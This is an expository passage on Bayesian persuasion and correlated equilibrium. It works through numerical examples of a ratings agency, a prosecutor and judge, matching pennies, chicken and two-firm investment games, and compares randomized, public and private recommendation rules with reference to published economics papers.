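The agency wants to maximize $(p_G + p_B)/2$, where $p_G$ and $p_B$ are again the probabilities that it recommends investing in a good and a bad market. The only constraint is the obedience condition for "invest", $p_B \le 0.55\,p_G$, which requires the firm's gains in good markets to cover its losses in bad ones.

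Raising $p_G$ increases investment and also loosens the limit on $p_B$, so the agency sets $p_G = 1$. The firm's expected payoff is then $(0.55 - p_B)/2$, so the agency raises $p_B$ to its limit of 0.55.

| What the agency does | $p_G$ | $p_B$ | Chance of investment | Firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reveals the state | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.275 |
| Sometimes recommends investing in a bad market | 1 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.15 |
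| Uses its best rule | 1 | 0.55 | 0.775 | 0 |

Without randomizing, the agency can't get more than 0.5. The only deterministic rule that recommends investing more often is to recommend it always, and the firm would disobey because investing at the prior loses 0.225 on average.

Randomizing keeps the firm from working out the state when it hears "invest". If it always heard "stay out" in a bad market, it would know after "invest" that the market was good. Under the agency's best rule, the firm's belief that the market is good rises only to the break-even point of about 0.645 after "invest". Compared with telling the firm the state, this rule raises the probability of investment by 0.275, all of it in bad markets, and lowers the firm's expected payoff by the same amount. The firm then gets 0, as it would with no adviser.

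The firm is also indifferent when it hears "invest", and we have assumed that it then does what the agency wants. This assumption matters little, because if the agency lowers $p_B$ to 0.54, the firm strictly prefers to obey and the chance of investment is still 0.77.

As before, a study can replace the agency's coin. In a version by Bergemann and Morris with a bank regulator and a depositor, the study is a stress test that solvent banks always pass and insolvent banks sometimes pass.

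### Would the agent be better off without the coin?

An agent who knows the state takes the best action in it, so no recommendation rule, randomized or not, can give the agent a higher payoff than full disclosure.

In the single-firm example, a ban on randomizing would lead to full disclosure, because revealing the state is the agency's best deterministic rule. The firm would then get 0.275 instead of 0. But that isn't true in general. Suppose the firm can choose between two sizes of investment. A small one gains 0.55 in a good market and loses 0.45 in a bad one. A large one gains 0.85 in a good market and loses 1.15 in a bad one. The agency values a large investment at 1 and a small one at 0.6.

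| What the agency does | Agency's payoff | Firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing, and the firm makes the small investment | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Reveals the state, and the firm makes the large investment or none | 0.5 | 0.425 |
| Recommends the large investment always in a good market and with probability 3/7 in a bad one, and otherwise none | 0.714 | 0.179 |

With only two states, a deterministic rule can reveal the state or reveal nothing. If the agency couldn't randomize, it would therefore choose to reveal nothing. The firm would lose the partial information it gets under randomization, and its payoff would fall from 0.179 to 0.05.

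### The prosecutor and the judge

The single-firm example is a version of the one Kamenica and Gentzkow used to introduce Bayesian persuasion. In their example, a defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge gets 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor gets 1 for any conviction.

If the prosecutor offers no evidence, the judge always acquits. If the investigation reveals the truth, the judge convicts 30 percent of the time. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and does so with probability 3/7 when the defendant is innocent. The evidence then points to guilt with probability $0.3 + 0.7 \times 3/7 = 0.6$, and half of those cases involve an innocent defendant. The judge convicts whenever the evidence points to guilt, despite knowing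 that 70 percent of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

The judge's verdicts are right 70 percent of the time, which is no better than acquitting everybody. Like the firm, the judge is indifferent when convicting, as the prosecutor wants, and certain of innocence when acquitting. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the second property is general. If some action is the worst one for the adviser in every state, the agent takes it under an optimal rule only when certain that it is the right choice. Otherwise the adviser could recommend it less often while making the other recommendations more convincing.

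### Concavification

Kamenica and Gentzkow solve such problems with a graph, using a method that Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler developed for repeated games. The horizontal axis shows the firm's belief that the market is good, and the vertical axis shows the agency's expected payoff given what the firm does at that belief. The payoff is 0 for beliefs below 0.645 and 1 from there on. Each recommendation moves the firm to a new belief, and Bayes' rule requires only that these beliefs, weighted by how often they occur, average out to the prior. The agency can therefore reach any point on the straight line between two points of the graph by mixing the two corresponding beliefs. The most it can get at each prior is the height of the lowest concave curve that lies on or above the graph. Economists call finding this curve concavification.

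For the agency, the curve rises in a straight line from 0 at belief 0 to 1 at belief 0.645, and is flat after that. At the prior of 0.5 its height is $0.5 \times 1.55 = 0.775$, as we found from the obedience condition. Under the best rule, the firm's belief is at one end of the sloping line, either 0 after "stay out" or 0.645 after "invest".

The graph also shows why the agency has to randomize. A deterministic rule can only leave the firm with a belief of 0, 0.5 or 1, but the agency wants that belief to be 0.645. With more states, a deterministic rule can produce more beliefs, and *Optimal Transport of Information* (2021) finds that with a continuous range of states, under some regularity conditions, the best rule needs no randomness.

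The jump in the firm's behavior at a particular belief matters. Kamenica and Gentzkow also consider a politician who sets a policy anywhere between 0 and 1 to match the socially best policy, and a lobbyist who decides what study to fund. The lobbyist's ideal policy is a weighted average of the socially best policy and a fixed target. If the socially best policy has more than half the weight, the graph is convex and the lobbyist should fund a study that reveals everything, but if it has less than half, the graph is concave and the lobbyist should fund no study.

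The method is easy to draw only when there are two or three states. Bergemann and Morris point out that it becomes much harder to use with several players, because players also have beliefs about each other's information.

### When an adviser gains from randomizing

*Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (Kamenica and Lin, 2024) shows that with finitely many states and actions, an adviser who can commit gains from randomizing if and only if the adviser benefits from being able to commit. This holds for almost all payoffs, meaning that the exceptions have probability zero if we draw the payoffs at random.

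Half of the proof goes as follows. Suppose a deterministic rule is best for the adviser. For almost all payoffs, the agent strictly prefers to follow each of its recommendations. Now suppose that in some state the adviser would prefer an action that the rule recommends in another state. The adviser could recommend that action in this state too, with a small probability, and the agent would still obey. This would make the adviser better off, which contradicts the assumption. So in every state the adviser has no wish to switch to another action that the rule recommends, and would follow the rule without any commitment.

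The agency is the opposite case, since its rule works only if it can commit to it.

Kamenica and Lin apply the result to grades. If a school gains by committing to a grading policy, such as a cap on the average grade, then its ideal scheme would give different grades to students who are alike in every way that matters to the school and employers.

If we draw all the payoffs at random, the share of cases in which the adviser gains nothing from commitment or randomization is at least $1/n^n$, where $n$ is the number of actions, and it approaches this figure as the number of states grows. With two actions and many states, it is about a quarter. In these cases the adviser can simply recommend their own favorite action in every state. The agent follows each of the $n$ recommendations if that action is the best on average over the states in which the adviser recommends it, which has probability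 $1/n$ with random payoffs. The prosecutor would be in this position if 70 percent of defendants were guilty, since the judge would then convict everybody. Real payoffs aren't random, so the share doesn't measure how often real advice should be randomized, but it does show that the exceptions go well beyond identical or opposed interests.

Randomized advice can also be inefficient. When the agent has only two actions, the adviser's best rule is always Pareto efficient, meaning that no other rule, obedient or not, would make the adviser or the agent better off without hurting the other. *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2025) shows that with more actions, the best rule is often inefficient. In one of its examples, a seller wants to sell any product, and a buyer will buy a product only when confident enough that it is the right one.

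Suppose there are two products, and the buyer's payoffs are as follows.

| | A suits the buyer (20%) | B suits the buyer (20%) | Neither does (60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys A | 1 | −3 | −2 |
| Buys B | −3 | 1 | −3 |
| Buys nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The seller's best rule is to recommend the product that suits the buyer, if there is one. If neither does, the seller recommends A with probability 1/6, B with probability 1/9 and otherwise nothing. The seller makes a sale about 57 percent of the time, and the buyer gets 0 on average. If the seller recommended A instead of B when neither product suits the buyer, and the buyer still followed the advice, the seller would sell just as much and the buyer would lose 2 instead of 3 in those cases. But a buyer who heard "A" would then expect to lose money and would stop following the advice.

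## Why must recommendations to several players sometimes be randomized?

Advice to a single agent can reveal something about the state, and with several players it can also reveal what the mediator told the others. Each player's best action depends on what the others do, so if the mediator's rule is predictable, every player can work out the others' recommendations and respond to them. This can make the rule fail even when the mediator has nothing to hide about the state and wants only to help the players.

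Suppose everyone knows the payoffs, to separate this problem from uncertainty about the world. An obedient rule is then a correlated equilibrium. A player learns from a recommendation only what the others are likely to have heard, and obeys only if the recommended action is best given that belief.

### Deterministic rules recommend pure Nash equilibria

A Nash equilibrium is pure if no player randomizes. When everyone knows the payoffs, a deterministic rule is obedient exactly when it recommends a pure Nash equilibrium.

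If the mediator always recommends the profile $a^*$, player $i$ hears only $a_i^*$ but is certain that the others heard $a_{-i}^*$. Obedience then requires $u_i(a_i^*,a_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(a_i',a_{-i}^*)$ for every player $i$ and every action $a_i'$, which is the condition for $a^*$ to be a Nash equilibrium.

The equivalence depends on the players knowing the payoffs, because an unknown state can by itself leave players unsure what the others were told. When they know the payoffs, a mediator who can't randomize can only choose among the pure Nash equilibria. In some games that is enough. For example, if both firms know the market is bad and the bonus for investing together is 1.2, "both invest" is a pure Nash equilibrium with the highest possible total payoff, so the mediator can recommend it every time. But some games have no pure Nash equilibrium, and in others a randomized rule does better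 than every pure equilibrium.

### Matching pennies

Two players each put down a coin, showing heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the coins match, and player 2 wins if they don't.

| Payoffs (player 1, player 2) | Player 2 shows heads | Player 2 shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 shows heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Player 1 shows tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In matching pennies, no deterministic recommendation rule is obedient. Whichever sides the mediator recommends, one player would lose by complying and win by turning their coin over. A fixed schedule, such as heads in odd rounds and tails in even ones, has the same problem because both players know the schedule.

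Now let the mediator randomize. Write $p_{HT}$ for the probability that player 1 hears "heads" and player 2 hears "tails", and define $p_{HH}$, $p_{TH}$ and $p_{TT}$ in the same way. When player 1 hears "heads", obeying contributes $p_{HH} - p_{HT}$ to their expected payoff and switching contributes $p_{HT} - p_{HH}$. Player 1 therefore obeys only if $p_{HH} \ge p_{HT}$. The other three conditions work the same way:

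| Who hears what | Condition for obeying |
|---|---|
| Player 1 hears "heads" | $p_{HH} \ge p_{HT}$ |
| Player 2 hears "tails" | $p_{HT} \ge p_{TT}$ |
| Player 1 hears "tails" | $p_{TT} \ge p_{TH}$ |
| Player 2 hears "heads" | $p_{TH} \ge p_{HH}$ |

Together they form a chain that ends where it began:

$$p_{HH} \ge p_{HT} \ge p_{TT} \ge p_{TH} \ge p_{HH}.$$

All four probabilities must therefore be equal, and since they add up to 1, each is 1/4. This rule is obedient because all the conditions hold with equality, and it is the only obedient rule in the game.

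Under any other rule, one of the players can gain by disobeying a recommendation. Suppose the mediator recommends heads to both players with probability 0.4 and each of the other three pairs with probability 0.2. When player 2 hears "heads", they believe that player 1 also heard "heads" with probability $0.4/0.6 = 2/3$, so they show tails instead.

Under the obedient rule, a player learns nothing about the other's coin from a recommendation. Either action then has an expected payoff of 0, so the players are willing to obey but gain nothing by it. Aumann remarks that a player in equilibrium randomizes only to keep others from deviating.

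A mediator who could make the players commit before seeing their recommendations would do no better, because the even distribution is also the only coarse correlated equilibrium of matching pennies. Forges and Ray point out that coarse correlated equilibria and correlated equilibria are the same in any game where every player has just two actions. Committing to tails in advance has the same effect as switching to tails after a recommendation of heads, because the player's action changes only in that case.

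The players of matching pennies don't need a mediator, since each could toss their own coin. More generally, correlation can't raise a player's payoff above the Nash level in any two-player zero-sum game. Each player can guarantee an expected payoff by randomizing alone, and the two guaranteed payoffs add up to zero. If an obedient rule gave one player more, the other would get less than they could guarantee by ignoring the advice. So a mediator can help both players only if their interests partly coincide.

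### A game where both players gain from randomized advice

In the game of chicken, each player can yield (L) or push ahead (R). The payoffs below come from an example in Zeng's *Derandomization of Persuasion Mechanisms*, which multiplies them all by a number that both players know.

| Payoffs (player 1, player 2) | Player 2 plays L | Player 2 plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays L | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
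| Player 1 plays R | 8, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the mediator wants to maximize the total payoff. The pair (L, L) gives 12, but a deterministic rule that recommends it isn't obedient, because each player could get 8 instead of 6 by switching to R. The pure Nash equilibria are (L, R) and (R, L), so the best obedient deterministic rule gives a total of 9.

The game has one more Nash equilibrium, in which each player independently plays L with probability 1/3. Against this strategy, L gives $6 \times \tfrac13 + 1 \times \tfrac23 = \tfrac83$ and R gives $8 \times \tfrac13 = \tfrac83$. Their expected total payoff is only 16/3, or about 5.33, because both players play R with probability 4/9 and get nothing.

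To find the best obedient rule, let $p_{LL}$, $p_{LR}$, $p_{RL}$ and $p_{RR}$ be the probabilities of the four pairs, with player 1's action first. When player 1 hears L, obeying contributes $6p_{LL} + p_{LR}$ to their expected payoff and switching to R contributes $8p_{LL}$. Obedience therefore requires

$$p_{LR} \ge 2p_{LL}, \qquad \text{and for player 2,} \qquad p_{RL} \ge 2p_{LL}.$$

The conditions for obeying R are $p_{RR} \le 2p_{RL}$ for player 1 and $p_{RR} \le 2p_{LR}$ for player 2. The total payoff is

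$$12p_{LL} + 9(p_{LR} + p_{RL}) = 9(1 - p_{RR}) + 3p_{LL}.$$

The mediator wants $p_{RR}$ to be 0 and $p_{LL}$ to be as large as possible. But the conditions for L together imply that $p_{LR} + p_{RL} \ge 4p_{LL}$. Since the probabilities add up to 1, $5p_{LL} \le 1$. So $p_{LL}$ can't exceed 0.2, and the total can't exceed $9 + 3 \times 0.2 = 9.6$.

The mediator reaches this bound only by recommending (L, L) with probability 0.2 and each unequal pair with probability 0.4. Each player then gets 4.8 on average, compared with 4.5 if the mediator chose between the pure equilibria with a fair public coin toss.

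A player who hears R knows that the other heard L, and expects a payoff of 8. A player who hears L assigns probability $0.2/0.6 = 1/3$ to the other having heard L and 2/3 to the other having heard R. With these beliefs, L and R are equally good. To make players strictly prefer to obey, the mediator can recommend (L, L) with probability 0.18 and each unequal pair with probability 0.41, which gives a total payoff of 9.54.

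The unequal pairs make (L, L) possible. A player who hears L would like to push ahead but would risk colliding with a player who heard R.

Forges and Ray give a formula for all games of this form. Let each player get $a$ if both push ahead and $c$ if both yield. If only one yields, that player gets $b$ and the other gets $d$, with $a < b < c < d$. If two yielding players get a higher total than an unequal pair, so that $2c > b + d$, the best rule recommends each unequal pair with probability

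$$p = \frac{d-c}{(b-a) + 2(d-c)}.$$

Here $d - c$ is the gain from pushing ahead against someone who yields, and $b - a$ is the loss from pushing ahead against someone who doesn't. With $a = 0$, $b = 1$, $c = 6$ and $d = 8$, the formula gives $p = 2/5$, as above. If a collision gave each player $-10$ instead of 0, $p$ would fall to 2/15 and the best total would rise to 11.2. A worse collision helps the players, even though they never collide under either rule, because it makes disobeying L more dangerous. If $2c < b + d$, an unequal pair gives a higher total than (L, L), and the mediator doesn't need to randomize.

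Randomized advice can't help if one action is always better than the other. Aumann considers a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 0. A mediator who tossed a coin to decide who defects would give them 3 each on average, but the player who heard "cooperate" would get 1 instead of 0 by defecting. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever a player believes about the other, so the only obedient rule tells both to defect.

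### Why the players must not see each other's recommendations

In chicken, a coin that everyone sees can't raise the total payoff above 9. Both players know how the coin landed, so in equilibrium they then play one of the game's three Nash equilibria. The total payoffs in these equilibria are 9, 9 and 16/3, so no average of them can exceed 9. A public coin can still make the outcome fairer by giving both players the same chance of being the one who pushes ahead.

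| How the players coordinate | (L, L) | (L, R) | (R, L) | (R, R) | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each randomizes independently | 1/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 5.33 |
| Mediator always recommends (L, R) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Public coin picks an unequal pair | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 9 |
| Private recommendations | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 9.6 |

We can picture the best private rule with five cards numbered 1 to 5. The mediator draws one card, tells player 1 only whether it is a 1 or 2, and tells player 2 only whether it is a 4 or 5. Each player pushes ahead on hearing "yes" and yields on hearing "no", so both yield on card 3. On hearing "no", player 1 knows that the card is 3, 4 or 5 and that player 2 will yield only if it is 3. Aumann's original 1974 example, which Forges and Ray describe, works the same way with three equally likely outcomes, A, B and C. One player learns only whether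 A occurred, and the other only whether C occurred.

If player 1 secretly saw the mediator's card, they would also push ahead on card 3 and get 8 instead of 6. If player 2 knew that player 1 could see the card, player 2 would still yield after "no", because player 1 would push ahead on cards 1, 2 and 3. Every card would then lead to an unequal pair, and the total would drop to 9. So the gain disappears even if only one player sees the card.

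The coin has to keep a player uncertain only if that player hears L, because they would switch if they knew that the other had also heard L. A player who hears R can work out the whole profile and still wants to obey.

In Zeng's version of the example, both players also know the state, which multiplies all the payoffs. The players' incentives and the best rule are therefore the same in every state. Any deterministic rule leads to a Nash equilibrium in each state and gives a lower total than the best rule. The mediator has no private information about the world and randomizes only to coordinate the players.

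### When correlation improves on a Nash equilibrium

In some games, such as Chicken, a mediator can improve on every Nash equilibrium. In *Extreme Equilibria*, Rudov, Sandomirskiy and Yariv (2026) study how often a given Nash equilibrium can be improved in games where everyone knows the payoffs. They find that the answer depends almost entirely on how many players randomize in that equilibrium.

If a Nash equilibrium is not a corner of the polytope of obedient rules, it lies strictly between two other obedient rules. Suppose the mediator wants to maximize an expected value, such as the average total payoff. One of those two rules then gives a higher value than the equilibrium, unless all three give the same value. The better rule may be correlated, or it may be another Nash equilibrium in which fewer players randomize.

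Rudov and colleagues prove that a regular Nash equilibrium is a corner if and only if at most two players randomize. Regular equilibria are roughly those that shift only slightly when the payoffs change slightly. In almost every game, all the Nash equilibria are regular.

Suppose players 1 and 2 play matching pennies, and players 3 and 4 play a separate game of matching pennies. If everyone tosses their own coin, all 16 combinations of heads and tails are equally likely. But the mediator could instead draw one pair of recommendations and give it to both pairs of players. Only four combinations could then occur, yet everyone would still obey, because each player cares only about their own opponent. The mediator could also give the second pair the opposite coins from the first. Because the two games can be linked in many ways without changing any player's incentives, the equilibrium with independent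 tosses is not a corner. Linking the games gains nothing here, since the players' payoffs always add up to zero, but almost no game has this kind of tie.

For players whose games are not separate, the proof counts constraints. With $n$ players who have two actions each, a rule consists of $2^n$ probabilities. At a corner, enough constraints must hold with equality to determine all of them. There are $2n$ obedience constraints, one for each player and recommendation, and one constraint that the probabilities add up to 1. Any other equalities must come from probabilities that are zero, so at most $2n+1$ action profiles can have positive probability at a corner. But in a Nash equilibrium where every player randomizes, all $2^n$ profiles have positive probability because the players randomize independently.

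| Players who randomize | Profiles used, $2^n$ | Most that a corner allows, $2n+1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 |
| 4 | 16 | 9 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 21 |

The count is harder if the players randomize over different numbers of actions. If one player uses four actions and two others use two each, there are 16 profiles, which is within the limit of 17 for a corner. But no regular equilibrium has these numbers of actions. The first player must be indifferent among four actions, which puts three conditions on the other players' probabilities, and those two players have only one probability each to adjust. In general, the number of actions a player uses, minus one, can't exceed the sum of the same figure for the others. Rudov and colleagues call this the polygon inequality, because lengths must satisfy the same condition to form the sides of a polygon. They show that whenever it holds and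 at least three players randomize, the equilibrium uses more profiles than a corner can.

By contrast, a regular equilibrium with exactly two randomizing players cannot be the average of two other obedient rules. Suppose it were. Each player is indifferent among the actions they use, so the obedience constraints between those actions hold with equality at the average. They must then hold with equality under both of the other rules, since neither rule can violate them. But in a regular equilibrium, only one belief about the other player makes a player indifferent, so under both rules every recommendation must leave the player who receives it with that belief. A player's recommendation then reveals nothing about the other's, so both rules are the original equilibrium.

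So if a game has only one obedient rule, as matching pennies does, then either that rule is a pure Nash equilibrium or exactly two players randomize.

A corner is a rule that would be the unique best choice for some goal, so it need not be a good outcome. In chicken, independent randomizing is a corner even though its total is 5.33 and the best obedient rule gives 9.6. If the mediator wanted the players to choose the same action as often as possible, independent randomizing would be the best obedient rule, with the players matching 5/9 of the time. Rudov and colleagues make the same point with another version of the game. Under the theorem, a mediator can therefore still help two players, but the value of correlation depends on the goal. With three or more randomizing players, there is room for improvement for almost any goal.

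Rudov and colleagues show that in almost every game, if more than two players randomize in a Nash equilibrium, some obedient rule gives a higher total payoff. For games with four or more players, they use the fact that adding to a player's payoff an amount that depends only on what the others do leaves that player's incentives unchanged. The obedient rules stay the same, but the total payoff changes. If no change the mediator could make to the equilibrium would affect the total, a tiny adjustment of this kind to the payoffs removes the tie.

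A higher total could still leave some players worse off. But in almost every game with $n$ players, if at least $8 + \log_2 n$ of them randomize, some obedient rule makes every player strictly better off. With a thousand players, 18 randomizing players are enough, and with a million, 28. The number grows slowly because each extra randomizing player doubles the number of goals that the proof can improve at once.

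### Coordinating a large group

Rudov and colleagues also calculate how much a mediator can gain in one example with a large group. Suppose each person decides whether to join something, such as a protest. The payoff is 0 for staying out and $f(\theta) = 8\theta(1-\theta) - 1$ for joining, where $\theta$ is the fraction of the group that joins. Joining is better than staying out only if between about 15 and 85 percent of the group joins.

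In a very large group, every Nash equilibrium gives everyone a payoff close to 0. One person's choice hardly affects $\theta$, so if the payoff from joining were clearly above 0, people staying out would join, and if it were clearly below 0, people joining would drop out. Deterministic rules and public coins therefore also give payoffs of about 0.

The best obedient rule gives an average payoff of 0.41. With probability 0.77, the mediator recommends joining to 65 percent of the group, chosen at random, and staying out to the rest. Otherwise, it recommends that everyone stay out. A person who hears "join" knows that 65 percent are joining and expects a payoff of 0.83. A person who hears "stay out" thinks there is a 45 percent chance that nobody is joining, in which case they would lose 1 by joining. That risk exactly offsets the chance of gaining 0.83, so they are willing to stay out.

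If the mediator publicly announced whether the protest was on, the people it told to stay out would join too. The mediator therefore has to cancel the protest 23 percent of the time to keep it from getting too crowded when it goes ahead. If everyone obeyed the mediator, it could get 0.55 by always sending about 60 percent of the group.

### One agent compared with several players

More information can't hurt an agent who decides alone, but in a game it can hurt everyone. If the mediator in chicken made its recommendations public, the players' average payoff would drop from 4.8 to at most 4.5.

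Even so, Rudov and colleagues observe that the one-agent problem is a special case of the problem with several players. Suppose a single firm must decide whether to invest in a market that is equally likely to be good or bad. We can replace the market with two extra players who play matching pennies, and call the market good if the first of them shows heads. As we saw, any obedient rule makes heads and tails equally likely, which matches the original prior. The extra players' incentives don't depend on the firm, so the mediator can tie the firm's recommendation to the first player's coin in any way that the firm will obey. The agency's persuasion problem then amounts to finding the best correlated equilibrium in a three-player game with known payoffs, where the mediator hides the first player's recommendation from the firm instead of the state of the market.

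| | One agent | Several players |
|---|---|---|
| What randomizing hides | The state | What the mediator told the others, and sometimes also the state |
| Whom it can serve | An adviser whose interests partly conflict with the agent's | The players themselves, or a mediator with other goals |
| Is there always an obedient rule without it? | Yes, for example recommending the best action in each state | No, since matching pennies has none |

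## Should players get the same recommendation or separate ones?

A recommendation is public if every player hears the whole message, even if it gives them different actions, and private if each player hears only their own part. In chicken, where the players know the state of the world, the mediator can improve on the Nash equilibria only with private recommendations. When the players are uncertain about the state, public recommendations are sometimes better. Which kind works better depends on how the players affect each other and on what the mediator wants.

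### Two firms that affect each other

Suppose a good market in the investment game now pays 0.4 instead of 0.55, and each firm's payoff changes by $\varepsilon$ if both invest.

| A firm's payoff | Good market | Bad market |
|---|---|---|
| It invests and so does the other | $0.4 + \varepsilon$ | $-1 + \varepsilon$ |
| It invests alone | 0.4 | −1 |
| It stays out | 0 | 0 |

If $\varepsilon$ is positive, each firm gains from the other's investment, perhaps because they can share suppliers, and economists call the firms' actions strategic complements. If $\varepsilon$ is negative, each firm loses from the other's investment, perhaps because they compete for the same customers, and their actions are strategic substitutes.

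The agency wants as many firms as possible to invest, and doesn't care whether they do so together. Let $p_G$ and $p_B$ again be the probabilities that a given firm hears "invest" in a good and a bad market, and let $r_G$ and $r_B$ be the probabilities that both firms hear it. A firm that obeys "invest" gains 0.4 in a good market, loses 1 in a bad one, and gets an extra $\varepsilon$ whenever the other firm hears "invest" too. The two markets are equally likely, so the factor of one half cancels, and the firm obeys if

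$$p_B \le 0.4\,p_G + \varepsilon\,(r_G + r_B).$$

In a good market, the agency should tell both firms to invest. This adds investment, and when $\varepsilon$ is small it also loosens the limit on $p_B$. A firm that hears "stay out" then knows that the market is bad and obeys. With $p_G = r_G = 1$, the condition becomes

$$p_B \le 0.4 + \varepsilon + \varepsilon\,r_B.$$

If $\varepsilon = 0$, the limit is 0.4 whatever $r_B$ is. The agency then faces two copies of the single-firm problem, so it doesn't matter whether the firms get the same recommendation.

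If $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the limit on $p_B$ is $0.5 + 0.1\,r_B$, so the agency wants both firms to hear "invest" together as often as possible. It does this by always giving them the same recommendation, so that $r_B = p_B$. Solving $p_B = 0.5 + 0.1\,p_B$ gives $p_B = 0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$. In a bad market, the agency makes one random draw for both firms, so either both invest or neither does. It can announce the result publicly, because each firm already knows what the other has heard.

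If $\varepsilon = -0.1$, the limit is $0.3 - 0.1\,r_B$, so the agency never wants to recommend investing to both firms in a bad market. The best rule has $r_B = 0$ and $p_B = 0.3$. In a bad market, each firm invests alone with probability 0.3, and neither invests with probability 0.4. The agency has to send these recommendations privately.

The table compares these rules with others that the agency could use in a bad market, assuming that both firms invest in a good market. For each rule, it gives the highest probability with which the agency can tell each firm to invest and still have the firm obey.

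| What the firms hear in a bad market | $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | $\varepsilon = -0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same thing | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Independent draws | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Never "invest" at the same time | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Advice without randomness | 0 | 0 |

The last row is 0 because a deterministic rule that sends a firm into a bad market does so every time the market is bad. The firm would lose at least 0.9 in the bad market and gain at most 0.5 in the good one, so it would disobey.

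When $\varepsilon = -0.1$, the best public rule sets $r_B = p_B = 0.3/1.1$, or only about 0.27. Under a public rule, firms that invest do so together, so each loses 1.1 in a bad market and must be at least 79 percent sure that the market is good. Under the private rule, a firm that invests in a bad market always does so alone and loses only 1, so 77 percent is enough. The agency could also publicly name one firm to invest alone. That firm would have to be only 71 percent sure, but the agency would get half as much investment.

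In their survey, Bergemann and Morris solve this game with general numbers and state the private rule for games in which a good market pays more than 1/2. But the rule works only if the payoff from a good market plus $\varepsilon$ is at most 1/2. Above that, the probabilities of the two firms investing alone in a bad market would add up to more than 1, so the agency has to have both firms invest in some bad markets. If a good market paid 0.7 and $\varepsilon$ were $-0.1$, the best rule would have both firms invest in 17 percent of bad markets.

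### What happens if the firms compare notes

Under the private rule, a firm that hears "invest" doesn't know whether the market is good or whether the other firm is investing too, which happens only if the market is good. If the firms compared recommendations and found that they differed, both would know that the market was bad, and the firm told to invest would stay out. Investment in bad markets would then fall from 0.3 to 0, which is worse for the agency than the 0.27 it could get by making its recommendations public from the start.

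Semi-private persuasion falls between public and private persuasion. *Bayesian Persuasion with Externalities* (Shaki, Gan and Kraus, 2025) defines it as persuasion where all players see the actions the mediator recommends to everyone, but each may also receive private information about the state. If players can only deviate alone, this extra information doesn't help the mediator, for the same reason that a mediator need only recommend actions. The mediator can do as well by announcing the recommendations publicly and saying nothing else.

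### Instrumental and intrinsic reasons

So far, the agency has cared only about total investment. It coordinated the firms' investments, or kept them from coinciding, because doing so made the firms more willing to obey. Bergemann and Morris call this an instrumental reason to correlate the players' actions. They also describe a manager who cares only about what a worker does. The worker cares what a supervisor does, but the supervisor doesn't care what the worker does. The manager links the supervisor's information to the worker's only because this makes the worker easier to persuade.

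A mediator can also have an intrinsic reason to prefer the same recommendation or separate ones, if its goal depends on whether the players act together. Suppose the agency only needs one firm to enter the market, and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. In a bad market, it can choose one firm by a fair coin toss and privately tell only that firm to invest. Each firm hears "invest" in half of the bad markets, which is the limit when $r_B = 0$, so it obeys. At least one firm always invests. If the agency gave both firms the same recommendation, a bad market would get no investment 44 percent of the time.

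In the same game, public recommendations are best for an agency that wants as many firms as possible to take part, while private ones are best for an agency that needs only one firm. An agency that needs both firms would use public recommendations even if the firms crowd each other.

| The agency wants | Bad market, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | Bad market, $\varepsilon = -0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| As many firms as possible | Both invest 56% of the time | Each invests alone 30% of the time |
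| At least one firm | Each invests alone 50% of the time | Each invests alone 30% of the time |
| Both firms together | Both invest 56% of the time | Both invest 27% of the time |

### Supermodular and submodular goals

A mediator's payoff is supermodular if one player's action is worth at least as much to the mediator when the others take it too. With two firms, this means that the agency's payoffs from "both invest" and "neither invests" add up to at least as much as its payoffs from the two cases where only one invests. If the inequality goes the other way, the payoff is submodular. For example, the payoff is supermodular if the agency only benefits when both firms invest, and submodular if it needs just one of them to invest. If the payoff is the number of firms that invest, the two sums are equal, which is why only the firms' own incentives mattered in that case.

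Roughly, supermodular goals favor public recommendations and submodular goals favor private ones. This is easiest to show when players don't affect each other's payoffs. In that case, Arieli, Babichenko and Sandomirskiy (2023) prove in *Feasible Conditional Belief Distributions* that the mediator can solve the problem in two steps. First, it chooses how each player's belief will vary with the state, as if that player were the only one. Then, within each state, it can link the players' messages in any way. With two firms and $\varepsilon = 0$, for example, the first step gives $p_B = 0.4$, and the second allows any $r_B$ from 0 to 0.4.

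If the goal is supermodular, the second step should match one player's high beliefs with the other players' high beliefs. When the players are also alike, they always hold the same belief, so the mediator can give them all the same recommendation publicly. A team leader can do this if workers are more productive when their colleagues work hard and all respond to news in the same way.

Arieli and colleagues also have an example with the opposite goal. A project is equally likely to be good or bad, and two workers each put in effort in proportion to the chance they think it has of being good. If the project is bad, the manager needs at least one of them to stay motivated. With public messages, the manager can do no better than to say nothing, which leaves both workers thinking the project has a 50 percent chance of being good. With private messages, the manager can send both workers the same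 message when the project is good. When it is bad, the manager sends that message to one worker, chosen at random, and tells the other that the project is bad. A worker who gets the first message then thinks the project has a 2/3 chance of being good.

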